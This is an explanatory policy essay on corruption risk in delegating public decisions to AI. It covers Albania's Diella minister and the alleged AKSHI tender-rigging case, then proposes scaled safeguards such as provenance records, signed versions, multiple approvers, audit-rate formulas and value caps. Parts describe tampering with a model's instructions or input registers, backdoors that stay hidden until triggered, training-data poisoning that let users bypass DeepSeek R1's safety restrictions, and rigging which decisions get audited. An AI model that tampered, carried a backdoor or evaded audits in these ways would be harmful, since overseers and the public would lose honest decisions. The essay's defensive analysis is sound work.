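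Brazilian mayors and Indonesian village heads were publicly responsible for the money, but someone who tampers with a model may remain unknown. Identifying the company that benefited may not help find them if its owners are as well hidden as those of the anonymous Czech companies. Requiring bidders to disclose their owners would therefore help deter tampering, even though such a rule is not about AI.

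The auditors also have to be honest. Brazil's comptroller recruits them by competitive examination, pays them well and sends them in teams of 10 to 15. They can't choose which projects to inspect, and their reports go online as well as to prosecutors and the police. In Indonesia, the auditors' ratings broadly agreed with those of Olken's engineers, so bribery can't have made the ratings worthless. But the experiment lasted only one round, and Olken warned that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors they came to know. He suggested rotating them.

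Even an honest auditor can miss fraud when relying on paperwork. The Indonesian villages reported prices accurately but overstated how much material they had used in their roads, which only digging into the roads could show. Bad records were still a useful warning, because villages that the auditors rated higher for administration had less money missing. That warning could disappear if an AI agent kept the records, because corrupt awards would come with complete receipts and well-argued explanations. Auditors who mainly checked procedures would then find fewer problems, and they would need independent evidence, such as the original bids or the finished road.

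## What happened when Albania put an AI minister over public tenders?

Audits deter corruption by making theft riskier for officials. Albania's government has promised to reduce it by giving part of the officials' work to software, which gains nothing from a bribe. In September 2025 it made an AI system called Diella a cabinet minister responsible for public tenders. Three months later, prosecutors accused the heads of the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders.

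### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it guided people to the right service. Microsoft provided OpenAI's language models through its cloud service. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) wrote the workflows and scripts that guide Diella's answers.

Prime Minister Edi Rama announced the promotion on September 11. He assigned Diella to oversee all public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

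Diella's work changed much less than its title. In January 2026 it was still helping people apply for government services, and the government expected it to start summarising bids soon, Jakes reported in The New York Times (*Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*). Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, called it technically still a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert whom Shehu interviewed, knew of no public evidence that it had begun making decisions on its own. Diella therefore had less authority than the software that handles routine unemployment claims in Kansas.

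According to Jakes, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that the AI minister had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That claim is hard to reconcile with the same article's description of Diella's work on tenders as still to come.

### The case against AKSHI's leaders

On December 16, 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecution, SPAK, announced measures against eight people. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were placed under house arrest. Two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, whom prosecutors describe as the group's leaders, evaded the police, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

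The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, from a newsletter that is strongly critical of the government, summarises the prosecutors' file. The alleged scheme worked like this:

1. AKSHI's leaders set conditions that excluded unwanted bidders. They classified some contracts as secret, which let them disqualify any company without a security clearance.
2. They inflated the maximum price. "The project is 2 million, we'll make it 4," the newsletter quotes Agasi as saying.
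3. The chosen company won, and other companies sent it false invoices to move the surplus out.
4. If a losing bidder complained, the group used threats or violence to make it withdraw.

In the most serious incident, kidnappers allegedly seized an IT businessman, showed him a list of seven tenders and threatened to kill him unless his company dropped its complaints. The company withdrew them immediately, and a member of the procurement commission confirmed the withdrawal in the computer system.

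One official told prosecutors that finished tender documents reached AKSHI's working groups from an email address that hid who had prepared them, according to Vox News' *Emirton Suli's testimony in SPAK* (2026). If that is true, the people officially responsible for writing the criteria were passing on someone else's text.

The two businessmen remained at large until the summer. Beqiraj was arrested in France on July 24 after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Albanian police caught Agasi, the last fugitive in the case, in the coastal city of Durrës on August 26, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). By late September the investigation had widened to suspected links with the police and the intelligence service, according to the Albanian news site Albeu's *Nga tenderët e AKSHI-t te komunikimet me SHISH-in,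 si u zgjerua hetimi* (2026). In October prosecutors were still investigating Karçanaj, who by then only had to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

These remain allegations, and no court has convicted any suspect. Some accounts say prosecutors have indicted the suspects, but IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in mid-August that prosecutors had charged several people but indicted nobody. It also reported that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Nobody has shown that anyone tampered with Diella.

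### Why the reported sums differ

News reports put the scale of the case at anything from €7.4 million to €1.5 billion. Most of the figures measure different things.

| Reported sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About €7.4 million | Tenders that prosecutors suspected, in an early report |
| 5.9 billion lek (about €59 million) | Combined maximum price of the 19 tenders they had investigated by August 2026 |
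| More than €40 million | Property, bank accounts and other assets that a court ordered seized |
| 2.1 billion lek (about €21 million) | AKSHI contracts with companies linked to Beqiraj, suspect or not |
| €750 million to €1.5 billion | Probably an error, with lek reported as euros |

The lowest figure comes from Charter97's *In Albania, The Creators Of The First Anti-corruption AI Minister*, which cites The Washington Post. The seizures covered at least 52 assets belonging to six people, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Seizes €40 Million in Assets in Expanding AKSHI Investigation*. An appeals court later partly overturned the seizures.

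Wikipedia's *AKSHI public procurement scandal* gives the highest figures. They can't be right if AKSHI's budget is anything like its 2026 plan, which set aside about €47.7 million for its ten main projects, according to Vox News' *Under the scrutiny of SPAK, AKSHI predicts 47.7 million Euros in investments* (2026). At that rate, €750 million would be almost 16 years of spending. But 750 million lek is roughly €7.5 million, close to the early figure.

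The Albanian Mechanism describes false invoices that add up to at least €34 million, including €10 million paid to a food importer for "cookies and chocolate". That total is a closer measure of the attackers' profit, the *v* in the payoff formula, than the sums above. A contract's maximum price includes the cost of real work, and the seized assets may have come from other activities.

The alleged bribes were much smaller. According to a seizure order quoted in Alfapress' *"Wine boxes" filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes*, a court found reasonable suspicion that Karçanaj received €200,000 from one person and boxes of cash from another. The order also mentions three properties, but the excerpt gives no total for the cash, so the full price of the director's alleged cooperation is unknown. If these allegations are broadly true, bribing the person in charge of the government's computer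 systems probably cost a small part of what it brought in.

### The purchasing model of November 2026

Rama presented a new system for public purchasing on November 17, 2026. A central purchasing body will plan and run tenders for ministries and other public bodies. AI will help analyse risks, draft tender documents and carry out the procedure, according to his speech in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

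Diella is to play a part in almost every step of the tender process. It will open a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that companies no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. Rama also said Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of maximum prices, and the review and evaluation of bids. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. In its summary, the government says technology will support every step, while decision-making "will remain human".

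Most of this is still a plan. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system and that Diella "is being prepared" to offer solutions for the whole process. The e-Albania chatbot is running, but these announcements don't show that Diella has evaluated a real tender.

The timetable is uncertain too. In September the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In October, according to a headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, she said its use would begin "within the autumn". The later date is more plausible because construction of the system was only about to start in mid-November.

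A week before the presentation, Rama had told a forum in Paris that the aim was public procurement "entirely with AI", according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. Both statements could be true of the same system. If Diella writes the specification, sets the maximum price, checks the bidders and ranks their bids, the official who signs the result still legally makes the decision. The system's effective authority would depend on how often that official chose a bidder other than the one it ranked first.

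The central purchasing body would also have the same staff and software handle many ministries' tenders, much as in the invented example of the 20 cities. Specialists may buy better than a small office that rarely runs a tender, but one act of tampering could then affect far more contracts.

Rama argued that Albanian purchasing is already competitive, saying that only 23% of contracts attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. Those figures are a poor measure of the kind of fraud alleged at AKSHI. Prosecutors accuse some of the businessmen of sham participation in tenders, and a tender with one real bidder and one accomplice counts as competitive because it has two bids.

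### Can anyone bribe a model?

Rama argues that Diella can't be bribed, threatened or talked into doing someone a favour. He told Jakes that Albanians are all related, which makes completely fair dealings difficult. A model has no relatives to favour. His argument is good for tenders in which the evaluator would have been the only corrupt person.

But a bidder can bribe the people who build the model, supply its data or operate it. Jakes reports that after the arrests, people asked whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption, or give it inaccurate data. Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, answered that "only time will tell", but noted that the government had not interfered in the investigation.

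Even if an untampered Diella had evaluated AKSHI's bids, it might not have stopped the alleged scheme. If officials had already written the criteria to suit one company, Diella would have selected that company by applying them correctly. The kidnapped businessman's withdrawal would have looked valid, since an official had confirmed it in the system. The false invoices were outside the tender.

Diella could help more with the earlier steps. Prosecutors allege that AKSHI sought equipment at several times its market value, and software that compared maximum prices with market prices might have flagged this. Letting a model draft the specifications could also take that job from officials who have a favourite bidder, but whoever writes the model's instructions could then rig the criteria.

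Editing a few lines of the AI's instructions would take fewer accomplices than the alleged scheme did, which could make it harder to expose. The alleged scheme involved agency heads, a police officer, a member of the procurement commission and several companies. Prosecutors had witnesses, as well as recordings that Agasi made of meetings in his own office. If someone edited the instructions, investigators could still trace the money, since the winner would have to pay whoever made the edit.

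### What AKSHI's position would allow

AKSHI manages public databases and government IT systems as well as e-Albania, according to Shehu. An employee there probably couldn't alter the weights of OpenAI's models, which run on Microsoft's service. But someone with the right permissions could change Diella's instructions or the information it receives. If a register wrongly showed that a company owed tax, for example, Diella might report the company as ineligible, and anyone who examined the model would find nothing wrong with it.

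Companies that maintain government systems may have similar access. One of the suspect tenders was for maintaining the State Treasury's server, and prosecutors suspect that the group gained access to transaction data through it, according to Alfapress. The allegation is about access to data, not about changing decisions. IT contracts still deserve particular care, because a company that rigs a tender for server maintenance may get a way into the systems that handle later tenders.

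AKSHI is also buying the technology for the reform. Vox News reported that the largest item in the agency's 2026 plan was modernising the public procurement system, at 1.15 billion lek (about €12 million) for that year, partly financed by a World Bank loan. This is probably the system that Rama described in November. Karçanaj no longer runs the agency, and the allegations against its former leaders don't implicate the staff working on this project. But a supplier that corrupted this purchase could gain influence over the system meant to prevent corruption in all other public purchases.

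The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but in August it had yet to set out in full how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews. In February Semanaj said it was still unclear whether anyone had trained Diella as an independent system. To judge how easily an insider could tamper with it, outsiders would need to know who can edit its instructions and the registers it reads, and who approves those edits. They would also need to know whether officials must justify rejecting its ranking, which would discourage them from overruling it, and whether anyone outside AKSHI keeps a copy of the logs, since a corrupt administrator could otherwise alter them.

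## Which safeguards should grow with authority, and by how much?

Officials who plan a system like Albania's have to decide how much protection it needs. Canada, the European Union and the United States already have rules that require more care with more important automated decisions. The research institute RAND has published security levels for companies that hold valuable AI models. None of these rules or levels measures how much an attacker could gain.

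### Rules that already become stricter

Canada has the most detailed scale for government decisions. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments assign each system one of four levels. Decisions at Level I have little or no impact, and any impact is usually brief and reversible. Those at Level IV have a very high impact that is often irreversible. Departments can automate decisions completely at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and a committee of cabinet ministers must approve a Level IV system. Departments must also consult at least one qualified expert at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV.

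The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. That is sensible, because a model has high effective authority if officers nearly always follow its advice.

The American rule, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), has a single threshold. A use of AI is "high-impact", with or without human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on areas such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before using them, have someone who didn't develop the system review the impact assessment, and watch for changes afterwards. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless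 their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The EU's AI Act also sets a threshold, using a list of high-risk uses. The list, in Annex III, includes decisions about public benefits, asylum applications and the dispatch of ambulances.

All three governments mainly consider harm to the people affected. For example, the European Commission's *Essential Services* page justifies the rule on benefits by their effect on people's livelihoods and fundamental rights. But harm can differ greatly from an attacker's gain. A family wrongly refused a disability benefit may lose its home without anyone making much money, while a contractor who rigs a tender may make millions at a cost of a few cents to each taxpayer. Choosing the winners of public contracts is on neither the EU's list nor the American list of uses presumed to be high-impact. An American agency could still decide that its tender model meets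 the general definition of high-impact, which covers effects on companies as well as individuals.

Canadian departments calculate a system's level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The risk that someone will exploit the system is one of many factors. If officials don't know the answer to a question, they choose the option with the lowest score. A system whose origins nobody can establish could therefore score lower, even though unknown origins are a reason to worry about tampering.

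### Do the rules cover tampering?

The EU's rule is the most explicit. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, protection must include measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. A supplier or an administrator with legitimate access might not count as an unauthorised third party. The poisoning requirement doesn't use that phrase, so a court could read it more broadly. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. found shortcomings in these provisions and hoped to inform the technical standards that will specify the details.

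Those standards are late, which is one reason EU lawmakers postponed the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets December 2, 2027 as the start date for the duties on the listed uses. A public authority whose system is already in use by then has until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before that. A benefits agency could therefore run a model for more than three years from now without having to meet the Act's requirements on poisoning.

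In Canada, departments must assess security risks and set up safeguards, but this duty is the same at all four levels. The American memo lists manipulation among the sources of risk, such as tricking a model into misclassifying an input. It leaves out the security of training data, which other federal policies may cover. It also tells agencies to share their custom-built models with each other, with exceptions for security and other reasons, although an attacker gains more from tampering with a shared model.

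RAND's five levels come closest to measuring the threat, because they depend on the attacker's abilities. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. However, the levels concern the theft of model weights, and only some of the measures, such as letting fewer people reach the weights, also help against tampering. Others, such as limiting how much data can leave a building, would stop a thief but not an employee who adds a sentence to the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent levels for tampering and recommended that the US standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance.

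### What should a scale for tampering measure?

A scale for tampering could start from exposure, the profit that one secret change could bring before anyone noticed it. An agency would estimate exposure by multiplying the profit a favoured party could make from one decision, the number of decisions the change could steer before a check revealed it, and the share of corrupted outputs that would take effect.

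In the example of 20 cities that let a shared model choose contract winners, the exposure is €7.5 million (200 tenders at €37,500 each). If those tenders were spread evenly over a year and the cities noticed tampering within a month, the exposure would fall to €625,000. Faster checks therefore reduce exposure even when the model's formal authority stays the same.

Exposure is the right measure for some safeguards but not all. One safeguard, the provenance record, is a tamper-evident record of where a model's data, weights and later changes came from. Another, the outcome audit, checks a random sample of decisions against the underlying evidence, without relying on the model that made them.

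| Safeguard | What it should grow with | How it changes the attacker's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and signed versions | Nothing: every model needs them from the start | Raises the cost of the attack (C) and the risk of being caught (d) |
| Approval of changes by several people | Exposure | Raises C and d |
| Independent second models | Exposure, especially for decisions without a clear right answer | Lowers the chance of success (p) and raises C |
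| Outcome audits | Profit from each decision | Raises d and lets the agency take back gains |
| Value caps | Accuracy of audits and size of the penalty | Limits the profit from each decision (v) |
| Delay before a decision takes effect | Time needed for checks, and difficulty of reversal | Reduces the profit the attacker keeps |
| Appeals | Harm to the person affected | Lowers the share of corrupted decisions that stand (s) and raises d |

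### Records and signatures from the start

An attacker may plant a backdoor years before a ministry gives the model any authority, so a provenance record started only then could miss the tampering. Keeping a record costs about the same whether the model makes 100 decisions or a million, so there is little reason to wait.

In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. Once someone had found the text, a provenance record could have shown which other models had learned from the same repositories, though it wouldn't have shown that the text was malicious.

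Signing protects the finished model. Whoever approves a version signs its files with a secret cryptographic key, and the agency's computers won't run anything without a valid signature. The signature should cover the weights, the system prompt and the pass mark, since an insider could change any of them. A signature proves who approved a file but doesn't prove that the file is harmless. Amazon's customers received the altered programming assistant as an official release, so a signature would only have confirmed that it came from Amazon. The people who train or configure the model therefore shouldn't hold the key.

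Agencies also need to keep old versions so that investigators can rerun past decisions. Under Canada's directive, departments must store every released version of the proprietary software in these systems, and the government must keep the right to test it. The American memo only encourages agencies to document the source of training data where practicable.

### How many people should approve a change?

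Requiring a second person to approve changes can stop a small fraud cheaply. Suppose the supplier in the invented example has to bribe everyone who approves a change, paying each person €60,000 in advance. Each person has an independent 20% chance of reporting the plot. A report stops the attack and leads to the €300,000 penalty. As before, an unreported attack has a 50% chance of working.

When the model decides the outcome in one city, the supplier expects to make €30,000 from the attack if one person must approve changes, and to lose €108,000 if two must. With 20 cities, the supplier still expects to make about €129,000 if seven people must approve, and it takes eight to make the attack unprofitable. The number of approvers has to rise only fourfold when the exposure is 20 times as large, but few agencies could run a system in which eight people carefully examine every change.

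Adding independent models has a similar limit. If each model costs €60,000 to corrupt and each attack has a 50% chance of working, two models are enough to protect one city, but protecting the 20 cities would take five. There may not be five suitable models that share no base model, engineers or training data.

Both calculations assume that the approvers are independent. Two approvers who report to the same director may offer no more protection than one if the director is the attacker, much as Mesa County's safeguards failed against the clerk who controlled them. An agency with a large exposure would probably gain more from a second approver in a different organisation than from a third or fourth in the same office.

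A second model is most useful for judging the quality of a proposal, where auditors have no right answer to compare with the score. Auditors can look closely at proposals where the two models disagree widely, though a disagreement doesn't prove that the first model is wrong.

### How many decisions should auditors check?

If auditors check a share *r* of decisions at random, and an audit of an altered decision reveals the tampering with probability *c*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* altered decisions is

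**1 − (1 − rc)^n**

The product *rc* is the chance of catching a particular altered decision. The attacker escapes only if all *n* of them get through. This table assumes that an audit recognises tampering 80% of the time:

| Share of decisions audited | Chance of catching 1 altered decision | At least one of 10 | At least one of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 8% | 80% |
| 5% | 4% | 34% | Over 99.9% |
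| 20% | 16% | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A 5% audit would almost certainly expose an attacker who steered 200 tenders, but it would miss a single large theft 96% of the time. Small audit samples work for elections only because an attacker has to alter many ballots to change the result.

The audit rate should therefore rise with the value of the decision. Suppose that when an audit reveals tampering, the agency cancels the award and the attacker pays a penalty *F*. From one altered decision worth *v* in profit, the attacker can expect (1 − rc)v − rcF. This is zero or less if the audit rate is at least

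**r = v ÷ (c(v + F))**

The formula is cautious, because it assumes that the attack costs nothing and always works. With a €300,000 penalty and audits that recognise tampering 80% of the time, it gives these rates:

| Attacker's profit from one decision | Share of such decisions to audit |
|---|---|
| €3,000 | 1.2% |
| €37,500 | 14% |
| €300,000 | 62.5% |
| €1.2 million | 100% |

For small profits, the required audit rate rises almost in proportion to the profit. It must also be higher if findings often go unpunished, as in the Indonesian villages Olken studied. If only half of the findings led to the penalty, auditors would have to check 25% of the decisions worth €37,500 instead of 14%.

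Matching the audit rate to the value of the decision can take fewer audits. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year. An attacker could make €3,000 from each of 900 of them, €37,500 from each of 90 and €300,000 from each of the other ten. Auditing 5% of all decisions takes 50 audits and has a 4% chance of catching an attacker who tampers with one of the ten largest. The rates in the table take about 30 audits and have a 50% chance. The agency might not save money, because large contracts take longer to examine.

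These rates deter someone who steers many decisions only if the agency searches for other altered decisions after finding one. A 5% audit of the 20 cities' tenders would find about eight of the 200 altered ones. If the cities cancelled only those eight, the supplier would keep the other 192, worth €7.2 million. If they cancelled all 200 after the first finding, before the supplier had collected any profit, it would make nothing. When the agency recovers everything, a rate high enough to deter one theft also deters any larger number, because each additional altered decision adds more risk than profit.

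The formula also assumes that audits succeed or fail independently. If the auditors can't recognise a certain kind of tampering, such as a few extra points for a well-written proposal, they will miss it in every file they audit.

### When auditing everything isn't enough

In the example, auditors miss one altered decision in five even when they check every decision. An attacker who could make more than €1.2 million from one decision would find that risk worth taking. In general, audits alone can't deter a theft worth more than cF ÷ (1 − c), so the agency can use this amount as a basis for a value cap. Above the cap, the model may advise, but people who have examined the evidence themselves should decide.

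The cap depends heavily on how often audits recognise tampering. If they did so 90% of the time, the cap would rise to €2.7 million, and at 20% it would fall to €75,000. To know how much authority it can safely delegate, an agency needs to measure that rate, which it can do by planting altered decisions among those that auditors check, much as airport security tests its screeners.

A cap on single decisions gives people a reason to split contracts, as officials did in Colombia. The agency should also limit how much the model can award in a year to one company, or to companies with the same owners. Someone other than the model should estimate the value of each contract.

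The delay before a decision takes effect should last as long as the slowest check that could reverse it, so that tampering can be caught before the attacker profits. If an audit takes three weeks and the payment goes out after one, the money may be gone when the auditors finish. EU procurement law requires buyers to wait at least ten days between announcing the winner of a larger contract and signing it, so that losing bidders can object. If the agency can't wait for the slowest check, it can pay in stages so that most of the attacker's profit can still be withheld or recovered.

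Some decisions can't wait for a full check. An ambulance dispatcher needs an answer in seconds, and a family without income may need a benefit this week. A benefits agency could pay first and finish checking later, though recovering mistaken payments from poor households can also cause hardship. An ambulance service has to rely on safeguards that work beforehand or immediately, such as a second model and a dispatcher who can overrule both models.

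Appeals are the one safeguard in the table that should grow with harm to the person affected, as the Canadian and American rules already provide to some extent. They also help reveal tampering when the losing party knows about the decision and can show that it was wrong. Whoever hears the appeal should look at the original evidence, because rerunning a corrupted model will only repeat its answer. Agencies should also investigate serious complaints that have been withdrawn, since a company in Albania allegedly withdrew one under threat.

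### Costs and weak points

These safeguards take money and time, which delegation was supposed to save. If an audit costs €2,000, the 30 audits in the example cost €60,000, or €60 for each of the agency's 1,000 decisions. If the model saves €200 per decision, the agency can easily afford them. If it saves €40, delegation costs more than it saves, and skipping the audits would only hide that. The same test applies to delay. If an agency needs an answer in five minutes but also needs a check that takes three weeks, it should ask whether it really needs the answer so fast.

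Attackers can also target the safeguards. Someone who controls the program that selects decisions for audit can make sure it never selects the altered ones, which reduces *r* to zero for the attacker whatever the official rate is. To prevent this, agencies can do as election auditors do and draw the sample in public, using dice, after the decisions are final. Signing keys and logs need similar care, since an attacker who can forge a signature can pass off an altered model as approved.

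People may also avoid a safeguard by changing how they classify a system. American agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the required practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reported on replies from some of the 28 agencies it had contacted. NASA and the Labor Department were among those that had met the requirements. A few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline, and FedScoop named the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security among those that were behind. Others had reclassified some of their uses. Reclassifying a system can be an honest correction, but it can also be a way to avoid the work. Agencies have to publish a summary when they decide that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't, so outsiders can at least question the decision.

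Audit rates that rise smoothly give people less reason to manipulate a contract's value than four levels or a single threshold do. Under the formula, reducing an attacker's profit from €40,000 to €37,500 lowers the audit rate only from 14.7% to 13.9%. Splitting a contract that would earn the attacker €300,000 into eight equal parts raises the chance that auditors catch at least one altered award from 50% to 61%. The value cap is still a threshold, but auditors would already be checking almost every contract just below it.

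False assurance is harder to prevent. An official who knows that a model has passed a security review, carries a valid signature and faces regular audits may stop reading its recommendations carefully. The agency would have raised *s* while trying to lower *p*. Legal compliance could have a similar effect, because a Canadian system can satisfy every requirement for Level II without anyone having tried to tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne propose that US intelligence agencies test the defences of AI developers and that private security companies try to poison leading models. Unlike paperwork, such exercises would provide evidence about the cost and success rate of real attacks.

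### Should some decisions stay with people?

Some people object to delegating certain decisions to AI, however good the safeguards are. Leaders of AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026, and Mills (2026) described the dispute for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, some employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

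Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He opposes letting AI govern but thinks it should have more freedom in many tasks, such as driving or designing drugs (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently.

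Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to the decisions of an ordinary ministry. Scoring a tender is a task, but awarding public money is also an act of government. Citizens may reasonably want that choice made by an official they can question and dismiss, even if a model would choose better. Auditing the model, however often, would not resolve this objection, because the objection applies even if nobody has tampered with the model.

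Tampering also weakens the comparison with self-driving cars. Accident statistics are good predictors of a car's safety if its failures have ordinary causes. But a model with a backdoor can have a perfect record until the trigger appears. The better its record, the more authority a government will give it, and the more an attacker can gain. A good record is therefore a reason to delegate only if the government also has checks that would reveal a deliberate attack.

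The alternative to a model is often an official, who can also be corrupt. Requiring people to decide every tender would not have stopped the alleged scheme at AKSHI. When the evidence is clear, the value is modest and there is time to correct mistakes, a well-audited model may be harder to corrupt than the office it replaces.

The case for keeping people in charge is strongest where the safeguards can't work. Mills also cites Amodei's argument that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. No value cap would make it safe to delegate the decision to launch a lethal strike, and nobody can reverse the strike afterwards. A €300,000 fine wouldn't deter a hostile state from corrupting the weapon, and a delay might defeat the weapon's purpose.

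Even a government that delegates a great deal to an AI model should leave decisions about the safeguards to people. These include who may change the model, which decisions auditors examine, and whether anyone acts on what they find. If the model made these decisions, an attacker who corrupted it could also switch off the checks meant to catch the attack.
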